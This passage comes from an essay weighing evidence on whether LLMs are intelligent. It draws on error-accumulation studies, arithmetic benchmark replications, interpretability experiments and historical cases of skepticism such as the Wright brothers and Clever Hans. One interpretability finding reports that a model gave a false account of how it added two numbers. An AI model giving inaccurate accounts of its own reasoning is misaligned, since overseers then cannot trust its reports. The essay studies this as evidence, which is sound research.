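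Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that models fail on larger puzzles because small errors build up. At each step a model has to attend to a few relevant symbols and ignore many similar ones. It does this slightly imprecisely, the imprecision adds up over a long text, and the model produces a wrong symbol once the total crosses a threshold. They found that the data do not fit a small, constant chance of error at each move, which would make accuracy decline gradually as puzzles grew.

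Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant chance of slipping, for an imaginary model that solves the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy if slips are independent | Accuracy if errors build up |
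|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 57% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 19% |
| 8 | 255 | 78% | 5% |

Small errors can therefore cause a steep collapse even if there is no size at which the model stops understanding the puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on eight tasks with three models, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorized solutions and supplied a simple rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed as it had in Apple's experiment, and it followed Raju and Netrapalli's curve.

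The formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the model was switching methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it follow one method, the formula worked. They also used their theory to improve a model by labeling each digit with its place in the number, which made it easier for the model to attend to the right digit. With these labels, a weaker Gemini model multiplied more accurately than a stronger one without them.

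That improvement is better evidence than the curves, since formulas with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines. Another version of the formula, which assumes uncorrelated errors, fitted about as well. One of the two researchers also works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.

Someone who makes a slip while copying out a thousand moves may still understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, and probably few would write out 255 moves without an error. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of unfairness "anthropofabulation", meaning that nonhumans are scored against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

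But a person with a pencil would probably notice an illegal move and go back, whereas the models of 2025 often didn't. Shojaee and colleagues also refuse to count solutions that a model gets by writing a program, comparing the model to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. Their rule makes sense for finding out what a model can do unaided, but less sense as a test of general intelligence, since people also use tools for long calculations.

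### School arithmetic with new numbers

Mitchell's example of the undersized kiwis comes from an earlier Apple study, *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues released in October 2024. For the main experiment, they took 100 questions from a well-known set of school arithmetic problems and wrote 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. Someone who can solve the original should be able to solve the rest. The 25 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, generally did worse on the new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

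Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. Their analysis accounted for differences in question difficulty and did not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change.

The other 12 may also have been affected. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a modest decline. It is also unlikely that all eight results were flukes. If no model were affected, about one in 20 would cross the usual threshold by chance, though models that answer the same questions may cross it together.

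Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers, which the original study had denied. Allowing for this removed the significant change in four of the eight models. They then varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt, and the causes turned out to differ from model to model:

- Microsoft's phi-2 got worse on the new versions when it did the sums itself, but not when it wrote a program to do them. Its difficulty seems to have been with large numbers.
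- A small Google model, gemma-2b, stopped getting worse when the examples listed the given quantities separately. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to which thing.
- Two other models got worse only with the original format, and for these Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns.

So the original conclusion holds for at most a few of the models. Długosz and colleagues tested only openly available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all old by 2026. They also left out the questions with irrelevant remarks, so Mitchell's example still stands as a finding about the models of its time.

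In both of Apple's studies, the researchers inferred from a drop in accuracy that reasoning was missing. But poor arithmetic, accumulated slips and faulty puzzles can also lower accuracy. A mistake supports a mechanism objection only if the suspected mechanism would produce it and the alternatives would not.

### Strange or jagged?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think people read too much into AI's odd mistakes. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they deny that a single scale could rank people, octopuses and chatbots. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with errors few people would make.

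They compare these errors to optical illusions. A creature that didn't see the illusions might find our mistakes ridiculous, but we don't conclude from them that we lack general intelligence. Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program mislabels it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained new programs on such images, using the labels that looked wrong to people. The new programs did well on ordinary photographs, so the original ones must have been detecting something real that people can't see.

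Chilson and Schwitzgebel also apply their argument to believers in AI intelligence. They say that an excellent score on an IQ test is no evidence of broad ability in a machine.

Mitchell starts from much the same facts. In The Yale Review, she describes AI as "jagged", excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at similar ones. A model may summarize a real book accurately and then, just as confidently, summarize one that doesn't exist. She concludes that any models of the world these systems contain are "not like ours". She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who expects great things of AI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

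Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept nearly all of this. They distinguish intelligence that acts like ours (*outwardly* familiar) from intelligence that works like ours (*inwardly* familiar), and they expect AI to lack the inward kind. The disagreement is about whether jaggedness is a defect as well as a difference from us.

Predictability could help to separate the two views. Most people see the same optical illusion every time, and psychologists who know how vision works can design new ones. If AI's odd mistakes are like illusions, researchers who understand a model's method should be able to predict which new questions it will get wrong. Mitchell calls the errors "bizarre and unpredictable". If they stayed unpredictable after careful study, that would suggest that the model lacks a stable ability, rather than having one that errors sometimes interrupt.

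The number of related tasks a failure affects also matters. Researchers could take a skill that a model appears to have and write a few hundred unfamiliar variations on it. A blind spot should cause failures on a few recognizable types of variation, while a lack of general ability should cause failures on many types. The result matters under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, since a system that fails across a wide range of tasks achieves fewer goals. They object only to conclusions based on a few failures. But they don't say how many failures would be too many, and Mitchell doesn't say how uniform a machine's abilities would have to be to satisfy her.

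Part of Mitchell's concern would remain whichever view is right. She wants to know what people can trust these systems to do, and a hospital has to worry about unpredictable errors even from a highly intelligent system.

### Reading and altering a model

An LLM turns each word into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers changes the list. Researchers can record all of these lists, which are the model's internal states, but nobody can tell what they represent just by looking at them.

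Researchers can read them with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the numbers alone. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model had never received a picture or description of the board, but their probe could recover which squares held which pieces.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model might not use it. So Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers to represent a different position. The model then predicted moves that would be legal in the altered position, which is good evidence that it had been relying on an internal board.

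In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a more elaborate method on one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, combines four steps:

1. Record the model's internal states on a large amount of text.
2. Train a second network to re-express those states as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might stand for Texas.
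3. For a particular prompt, trace which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the answer.
4. Turn a feature down, or put in a different one, and check whether the answer changes as the tracing predicts.

Researchers gave a language model a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and its internal features for Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorized a link between the question and "Austin" would not be expected to change its answer this way. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route through Texas, so the model was partly reasoning and partly using an association.

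In another experiment, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had evidently prepared for a word several places ahead, even though it was trained to predict the next word.

To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined them. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation was false, so a model's explanation of its own reasoning is poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

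These results establish some structured, multi-step processing in at least one LLM, but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they naturally published examples they could explain. The second network is also only an approximation of the model, which is why the fourth step matters so much.

Later in 2025, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Wes Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model keeps an internal count of the characters since the last line break and compares it with the line width. After working out this mechanism, the researchers found short strings of characters that disrupt the count, which they called visual illusions. The finding bears on the comparison with optical illusions because,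 in this case at least, an odd failure had an orderly cause, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found evidence on the other side in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a small model, with the same basic design as an LLM, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between two bodies is proportional to

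m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

They trained the model a little further, this time to predict forces. If it had been using Newton's law, this small amount of training should have been enough to get the forces right. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's. When they repeated this on different samples of solar systems, they got a different wrong formula each time. They concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb that worked for the orbits but didn't carry over to a new task.

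Vafa and colleagues named a specific law and worked out what a model that had learned it should do next. Their method is a good answer to skeptics and believers who argue about "world models" without saying what would count as one. The result is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without understanding the underlying law.

The small model's failure to infer the right law is weaker evidence about intelligence. Johannes Kepler was clearly intelligent, and he described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. The small model was also trained only on orbits. LLMs have been trained on physics textbooks, but Vafa and colleagues found that several large models of 2025 also failed to infer the right law from examples of forces in a similar test.

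The results from the Othello and orbit models are compatible. The Othello model had learned something close to the true state of its small world, while the orbit model had learned shortcuts. Whether an LLM reasons or relies on shortcuts probably depends on the task.

### What would satisfy a mechanism skeptic?

Some objections about mechanism are already answerable. Block objected to a machine that only looks up stored replies, and an internal intermediate step, such as representing Texas, is the kind of step that distinguishes an LLM from such a machine. But Searle objects to every program, so no discovery about how a particular program works could meet his objection.

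In her essay, Mitchell explains why she thinks LLMs don't understand the world as people do, but she doesn't name an internal finding that would change her mind. Her reasons include their lack of a body, curiosity and any concern about consequences. Marcus came closer by naming models of the world as what he had thought was missing, and he now accepts that GPT-6 Astra uses some. But he never specified how complete such a model must be, or how researchers should look for it.

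The experiments suggest two requirements that a skeptic might fairly set. The first is that researchers find internal states that represent the relevant parts of a problem, and show that changing those states changes the answer in the right way. The second is that the model use the same machinery on unfamiliar problems. Li and Lindsey and their colleagues met the first requirement in particular cases, and Vafa and colleagues' model failed the second. A skeptic who adopted both would also have to name the tasks, because finding a two-step process for state capitals is little evidence that a model uses one for medical diagnosis.

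A skeptic should then check whether people would pass the same test. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew it continuing to curve, although it would go straight. These students could presumably catch a ball, so they too could predict motion well without knowing the right law. Many people also add 36 and 59 by estimating and adjusting. If using shortcuts rules out intelligence, then much human thinking isn't intelligent either.

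A skeptic might instead require that the machine work the way a brain does. People pass that test automatically, but it would exclude an intelligent alien. It also requires knowing which features of the brain matter, and researchers have guessed wrong about this before. Some had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback connections like the brain's, which carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found that a network without them could do the tasks they tested.

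Nobody has traced the step from Dallas to Texas in a human brain as Lindsey and colleagues did in Claude. A skeptic may reasonably want more evidence from a machine trained on human writing than from a person, and findings like theirs can provide it. But if she requires a complete account of the mechanism before granting that a machine reasons, she is asking for something nobody can yet supply for a person.

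## Were earlier technologies accepted once they worked well enough?

People agreed that airplanes fly before they had a complete theory of lift. Critics of AI skeptics say that people doubted many inventions but stopped once the inventions worked. They conclude that doubt that persists after people can see a machine working must be of a different kind. The political scientist Yascha Mounk makes a similar argument in an essay about people who deny what AI can do. *Why Are We Still So Skeptical About LLMs?* (2025), a post by a blogger at Stanford, gives a simpler version. Written after an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, it recounts a colleague's joke that refusing to trust AI was like refusing to trust a newly invented calculator and doing every multiplication by hand.

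The argument assumes that people accepted earlier inventions once they worked, and that AI skeptics are denying the same sort of thing that doubters of those inventions denied. Powered flight is the usual example.

### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his day, set out his main argument against flying machines in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). If an inventor doubled every dimension of a flying machine, it would weigh 2³ = 8 times as much, because weight depends on volume, but its wings would have only 2² = 4 times the area. Each square meter of wing would then have to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that the first successful machine would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He argued that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force.

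His arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ · ρ · v² · S · C

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. To double the lift on each square meter, the machine has to go √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. So the larger copy can fly, provided its engine is powerful enough for its weight. Newcomb had found a real disadvantage of size, but not the size at which flight becomes impossible. He also pictured the wing as a stiff sheet of metal, whereas Wilbur and Orville Wright stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced them with wire.

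In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight, Newcomb published another objection, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints. He argued that only speed holds the machine up, so a pilot who slows down to land will fall. Gliders were already a counterexample, since they land without an engine. The Wrights had achieved properly controlled gliding by the autumn of 1902, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*.

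Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. According to Today in Science History, he thought in the same 1903 article that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird. He denied only that people could fly long distances with "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force", words that Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later held against him. The Wrights refuted this definite claim using wood, cloth, wire and a gasoline engine.

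By September 1908 Newcomb had given up the argument about size. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, summarizes an article in which he took it as settled that people could fly and asked whether flying would be of any use. He thought not, mainly because a machine that can't stop in the air for repairs would be too dangerous for commerce. He had already raised this objection in 1901, alongside the argument about size, so it wasn't a new demand made after the first had been met. It also proved wrong. In 1919 two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew across the Atlantic without stopping.

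### Why Scientific American disbelieved the Wrights

The Wrights made four flights on 17 December 1903, the longest covering 852 feet. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles, in circles over a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio. A public road, a trolley line and a railroad ran past the pasture.

Scientific American had mentioned the 1903 flight as a success in June 1904, but its editors did not believe the much longer flights of 1905. They had learned of these from a French automobile paper, which had printed a letter from the Wrights to Ferber, a French army captain. On 13 January 1906 they published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*. Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* quotes the editors, who found it hard to believe that American newspapers, "alert as they are", had missed such sensational events. The editors saw no reason to rely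 on French reports until the Wrights supplied more information.

The editors of Scientific American disbelieved the Wrights' flights because the local papers hadn't reported them. A lack of press reports is decent evidence when reporters would have covered the event, but Dayton's reporters had hardly looked. In 1904 the Wrights invited the Dayton and Cincinnati papers to a trial. A dozen or so newspapermen came, but the engine ran badly and the machine hopped about 60 feet. One or two returned the next day, and none came after that. The local papers printed nothing about the flights because their editors didn't believe in them either. Fred Kelly, who tells the story in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, later asked Dan Kumler, who had been city editor of the Dayton Daily News, about the paper's lack of coverage. Kumler said "We just didn't believe it," even though trolley passengers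 had kept coming to the office to ask about the flights.

Kelly, the Wrights' authorized biographer, insists that they were not secretive, but East Carolina University says they avoided reporters and photographers for fear that rivals would discover how they controlled the machine. In Smithsonian magazine's *1908*, the historian Tom Crouch explains that they also stopped flying from the autumn of 1905 until the spring of 1908 because they wanted a patent and a signed sales contract first. Some early reports had also been wildly wrong, such as the Virginian-Pilot's description of the December 1903 flights as a three-mile journey over the sand hills.

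People who doubted the Wrights' flights in January 1906 therefore had some excuse, but the editors of Scientific American had less than most. Amos Root, a beekeeper, had watched the Wrights fly their first full circle in September 1904. Kelly says that Root sent the magazine his account, free to use, and that the editor made no effort to look into it.

In March 1906 the Wrights sent the Aero Club of America a statement that named 17 witnesses. The editor of *Scientific American* sent each of them eleven questions, and eleven people replied. He also asked Octave Chanute, an engineer who knew the Wrights well, to verify a statement Chanute had made to a German journal. On 7 April the magazine published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, which treats the flights as fact. In December it ran an editorial titled *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane*.

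The witnesses' replies gave the editors the information they had asked for in January and convinced them, although they still had no photographs. The inquiry wasn't fully independent, because the Wrights had chosen the witnesses, but eleven people would have had to mislead the magazine together.

### Who was convinced at Le Mans

Members of the French Aero Club had received similar evidence sooner and rejected it. In December 1905 an American member, Frank Lahm, cabled family in Ohio to ask for an investigation of the reported flights. His brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, went to Dayton, questioned a banker's family and a farmer who had seen the flights, and was completely convinced. When the club heard his letter, according to Kelly, nearly everyone except Lahm and Ferber remained skeptical. Several Frenchmen were trying to build flying machines, and many members did not want to believe that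 Americans had already succeeded.

They also had a better reason for doubt. American Heritage recounts that Chanute described the Wrights' gliders to a French audience in 1903, and that French experimenters tried to match the results, failed, and concluded that the Wrights had not achieved much. Failure to reproduce a result counts against it if the copy is accurate, but Chanute had not fully understood the machine, and the French had misunderstood what he told them.

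On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew in public for the first time, at a racecourse near Le Mans. He stayed up for one minute and 45 seconds, about 30 feet above the ground, and made two wide turns. Dayton History Books' *When Wilbur Wright Won France* reports that Edouard Surcouf, a balloonist who had doubted the Wrights, saw the flight and called the disbelief the greatest error of the century. Louis Blériot, who built and flew airplanes, said the Wright machine was better than the French ones. Members of the British Aeronautical Society crossed the Channel to watch Wilbur fly and went home convinced. He made more than a hundred flights over the next few months and took passengers on about sixty of them.

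The best-known convert at Le Mans was Ernest Archdeacon, a leading patron of French aviation. Before the flight, he told people in the grandstand what was wrong with the machine's design. Afterward he accepted that Wilbur had flown but still disputed whose machine was superior. He told the New York Herald that French machines could do as well, and were better because they had wheels and needed no starting rail. He had a fair point about the wheels. *Ernest Archdeacon Didn't Say That* (2026) traces the handsome apology that several histories credit to him, for having accused the Wrights of bluffing, to a journalist, François Peyrey. Five books published between 1989 and 2015 attributed Peyrey's words to Archdeacon.

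The French already knew that people could fly before they saw Wilbur's 1908 flight. That January, Henri Farman had flown a one-kilometer circle in France and won a prize that bore Archdeacon's name. But they had doubted the Wrights' claim to have flown in 1905. Wilbur's flight didn't strictly prove that claim, but he banked and turned with a skill that nobody else had, and it was hard to see how he could have learned it without years of practice.

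The US Army was slower still to accept the airplane. In 1905 its Board of Ordnance told the Wrights that it would do nothing until a machine had flown horizontally with an operator aboard. The standard was sensible, and the Wrights had met it two years earlier, but nobody at the Board tried to find out whether they had. In 1908 the Army signed a contract that fixed the tests in advance. The machine had to carry two people for an hour, reach 40 miles an hour and hold enough fuel for 125 miles.

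| Who doubted | What they doubted | What moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Editors of Scientific American | That the Wrights had made long flights in 1905 | Written answers from eleven witnesses in 1906 |
| Most of the French Aero Club | The same | Seeing Wilbur fly in August 1908, after Weaver's interviews had failed to persuade them |
| US Army | That the Wrights had a working machine | Reports of European interest led to the contract, and trials from September 1908 supplied the proof |
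| Newcomb | That a machine made from known materials could carry a man far | Unknown, but he had conceded by September 1908 |
| Archdeacon | That the Wright machine would fly well | Seeing it fly, though he did not accept that it was better than French machines |

The Wright brothers had a practical airplane in 1905, but most doubters accepted this only about three years later, when they could check the claim or someone they trusted had checked it. Anyone can try a chatbot, so lack of access explains much less of today's skepticism about AI. It still explains some, since outsiders usually can't see what a company trained its model on.

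That people wrongly doubted flight is very little evidence that they are wrong to doubt some other machine, because the doubters people remember are mostly the ones who turned out to be wrong. One of the Wrights' acquaintances said that people would fly when somebody discovered perpetual motion. He was wrong, but inventors of perpetual motion machines also wrote to the War Department, and the officials who ignored them were right. Newcomb was mistaken about airplanes, but he was right to warn against reasoning that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." His example was an expedition that Congress had funded to make rain in Texas with explosives, which scientists had called absurd.

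### Diamonds and urea

People argued about whether the Wrights had flown. In other cases, everyone could agree on what had happened and still disagree about what the product was.

In December 1954 Tracy Hall, a chemist at General Electric, made diamonds by putting carbon under enormous pressure and heat in the presence of a metal. The company announced the result in February 1955. Inventors had claimed to make diamonds since the nineteenth century, but nobody had been able to repeat their work. Hall's colleagues repeated his, and X-rays showed that the crystals had the structure of diamond, though not where they had come from. In 1993 researchers from the company admitted that another of its first diamonds, which a colleague of Hall's thought he had made, was natural. This did not affect Hall's result, because by then factories were using the process to make diamonds by the ton.

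Laboratory-made diamonds have the same arrangement of carbon atoms as mined stones, so chemists had no reason to deny that they were diamonds. But the US Federal Trade Commission's advertising guides for jewelers defined a diamond as a *natural* mineral until July 2018. The Commission then removed the word, reasoning that the definition was no longer accurate when laboratories could make stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties. Sellers still have to tell customers that a stone came from a laboratory.

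The new definition came more than sixty years after Hall's experiment, though the Commission had not spent that time doubting his evidence. Its rules exist to protect buyers, who may care where a stone came from even if no jeweler could tell the difference by eye. An old definition can survive because it serves a purpose or because nobody has bothered to change it.

The case of urea concerns a larger theory. Vitalists held that living things depend on some force that ordinary chemistry lacks. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler was trying to make ammonium cyanate, which chemists class as inorganic, and got urea, a substance in urine:

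NH₄OCN → CO(NH₂)₂

Wöhler told his teacher, Jacob Berzelius, that he could make urea without a kidney. His reaction only rearranged the atoms of the starting material. Textbooks long taught that this experiment destroyed vitalism.

Historians have rejected the story that Wöhler's synthesis of urea ended vitalism. Douglas McKie called it a chemical legend in 1944, and in 2000 Peter Ramberg traced how later writers had built it up. Nobody disputed that Wöhler had made urea. But the cyanate he made it from came from animal material, so a vitalist could say that the living ingredient had been present from the start. Urea is also a waste product, which some chemists placed on the border between the living and the lifeless. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe answered the objection about ingredients for another substance, acetic acid, by making it from the elements. But making an organism's chemicals does not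 explain how the organism grows, and the embryologist Hans Driesch was still defending a form of vitalism in the early twentieth century.

The vitalists who retreated in stages resemble the AI skeptics whom critics accuse of moving the goalposts. Some vitalists probably were evading the evidence. But "chemists can't make this substance" and "chemistry can't explain life" are separate claims, and Wöhler had refuted only the first. Vitalism lost support gradually as researchers explained one living process after another, and no single experiment forced everyone to abandon it.

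### A horse and a phonograph

Doubters have also been right about machines and animals that seemed to work. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was showing crowds a horse called Clever Hans that could apparently do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission that included a circus manager, a zoologist and the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery, and Hans could often answer strangers' questions when his owner was away.

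Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse more carefully. In some trials nobody present knew the answer, and in some Hans wore blinkers that kept him from seeing the questioner. Hans was usually right when he could see someone who knew the answer, and nearly always wrong otherwise. Pfungst noticed that the questioners leaned forward slightly as the tapping began and straightened up, without realizing it, when it reached the right number. When he made these movements on purpose, he could make Hans start and stop tapping without asking a question.

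The commission was right that von Osten was honest, but it had looked for fraud and hadn't considered that he might be giving the answers away without meaning to. Pfungst tested the horse under conditions in which a horse that calculates would behave differently from one that reads people. The same test can clear a machine of suspicion if the machine still answers correctly when nobody involved knows the answers.

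Between 1915 and 1925, Thomas Edison's company wrongly persuaded large audiences that its phonographs sounded the same as a live singer. At its "tone tests", a singer stood beside a phonograph and sang along with her own recording, stopping now and then while the record played on. Sometimes the hall was darkened, and the audience had to guess whether it was hearing the singer or the machine. Newspapers repeatedly reported that people could not tell.

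Anyone who plays those records today can tell at once that they aren't hearing a live singer, because the highest and lowest sounds are missing and the surface of the disc hisses. One of the singers, Anna Case, later admitted that she had matched her voice to the phonograph's. In a fairer test, she would have sung as she normally did, and listeners with no stake in the result would have compared her voice with the recording. Instead, the company selling the phonograph chose the singers, the songs and the arrangements in the hall. Audiences were also comparing the machine with other phonographs they had heard, and by that measure it was very good.

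In both cases the public had seen or heard the thing work, but had not seen a comparison that would have shown whether the impressive explanation or the ordinary one was right. A skeptic who asks for such a comparison is doing what Pfungst did, as long as she will accept the result.

### Is thinking like flying?

When Wilbur Wright circled the racecourse, nobody in the grandstand asked whether he was really flying. Going around a field at treetop height counts as flying on any definition, even though the word was imprecise. Historians add "powered", "sustained" and "controlled" when they say what the Wrights did first, and some of Dayton's editors didn't distinguish their machine from a balloon. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester found the machine so crude that he was almost surprised it held together, but he did not treat its crudeness as a reason to deny that it flew.

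People who watch an LLM solve a problem have no comparable agreement about what would make it intelligent. People have even used the airplane comparison to support opposite conclusions. In 1996 Hofstadter said a machine could play chess without thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. In 1997 the AI researcher Drew McDermott said that denying that the chess computer Deep Blue thinks about chess was like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

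Whether something counts as the real thing can depend on what it does, how it is structured, or where it came from. An airplane counts as flying because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A stone is a diamond because of how its carbon atoms are arranged, even if it is never used for anything. A wine is Château Latour only if it comes from that estate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a chemically perfect imitation would still be a fake, whereas any vodka is real vodka no matter who made it.

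Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by how well an agent achieves goals, which makes it like flying. Feser treats it more like diamond or gold, which something can resemble without having the same nature. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland distinguished simulated diamonds, which are made of glass or something similar and only look like diamonds, from synthetic diamonds, which are real diamonds made in a factory. He suggested that the aim of AI was synthetic intelligence, meaning genuine intelligence made by people.

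This rebuts the view that an artificial thing must be an imitation, but it doesn't show whether an LLM is one. Hall's colleagues could X-ray his crystals because they already knew what arrangement of atoms to look for. There is no agreed equivalent for intelligence, so a skeptic and a believer can both accept Haugeland's distinction and still disagree about how it applies to ChatGPT.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think was about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that airplanes fly but not that submarines swim, which is an accident of the language. Russian has a common verb, *plavat'*, for what both fish and ships do, and no one thinks this reflects a better understanding of submarines.

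Part of the argument about AI is like this, but Dijkstra's comparison leaves out the expectations that a word can create. Calling a submarine a swimmer would not change what anyone expected it to do, whereas someone who says that a program *understands* medicine expects it to cope with patients unlike those in its training data. If the program fails with such patients, the description was wrong, and relying on it could hurt people.

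The comparison with earlier inventions therefore fits some skeptics much better than others. Anyone who said that no program would ever prove an important theorem is now where Newcomb was in 1908, and should concede as he did. A mechanism skeptic is more like someone who watches Clever Hans tap out the right number and wants to know how he does it. A working machine alone isn't an answer to her question. So a doubt that persists after a machine succeeds isn't necessarily a matter of faith, because it may never have been about whether the machine would succeed.

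### Using a machine and calling it intelligent

The calculator joke illustrates the difference between trusting a machine and crediting it with intelligence, since people trust calculators but almost nobody calls them intelligent. Chen and colleagues use the pocket calculator as their clear case of something without general intelligence. The joke is a better argument for using AI, but still not a very good one, because a calculator practically never gets a multiplication wrong, while the blogger who repeats the joke mentions having to fix minor bugs in the scripts that ChatGPT writes.

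If widespread use were the standard for AI intelligence, LLMs would already meet it. Elon University found in early 2025 that 52% of American adults used them. That October, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's population, less than three years after its release.

Users' beliefs about these systems are less clear. In the same Elon University study, 49% of users said the model they used was smarter than they were. The study questioned only about 500 users, so the figure could be off by around five percentage points either way. "Smarter" is also vague. Someone may mean only that ChatGPT can supply more facts than they can, which is also true of an encyclopedia.

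Another survey from 2025 suggests that many people would not describe what ChatGPT does as thinking. The Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, asked Americans what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. 45% said that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Both beliefs are false, and both describe something close to Block's look-up table. If these people doubt that ChatGPT is intelligent, better information about how it works might change their minds, as it might for some of those who think it is smarter than they are.

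Turing foresaw the gap between what machines would do and how people would describe them. In 1950 he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. He predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction concerned language rather than how well computers would play the imitation game.

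Turing's prediction had arguably come true in casual speech by 2000. People waiting for a slow computer said it was thinking, and nobody corrected them or took this as a claim about minds. But Turing had written about educated opinion, and he was wrong about when that would change. When Chen and colleagues credited LLMs with human-level intelligence in 2026, other researchers contradicted them in the same journal.

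Educated opinion may still change as Turing predicted, only later than he expected. The evidence for machine thinking could improve, or a generation that grows up talking to chatbots could find it odd to object. The Federal Trade Commission dropped the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond without any new discovery about diamonds, and English speakers could likewise come to say that machines think without any new evidence.

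## When is a position unfalsifiable, and is that always a fault?

In their *Nature* essay, Chen and colleagues complain of hypotheses that are "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". Their complaint draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of what separates science from dogma, which he worked out in the winter of 1919–20.

Popper knew followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler, and noticed that they saw their theories confirmed everywhere. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he recalls describing a child's case to Adler, who immediately attributed it to feelings of inferiority, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

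Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. The first man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both actions, it gives no reason to expect either.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear shifted slightly away from it. Astronomers checked this in 1919 by photographing stars during an eclipse, and found the shift. If they had found none, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, meaning that it rules out some possible observation.

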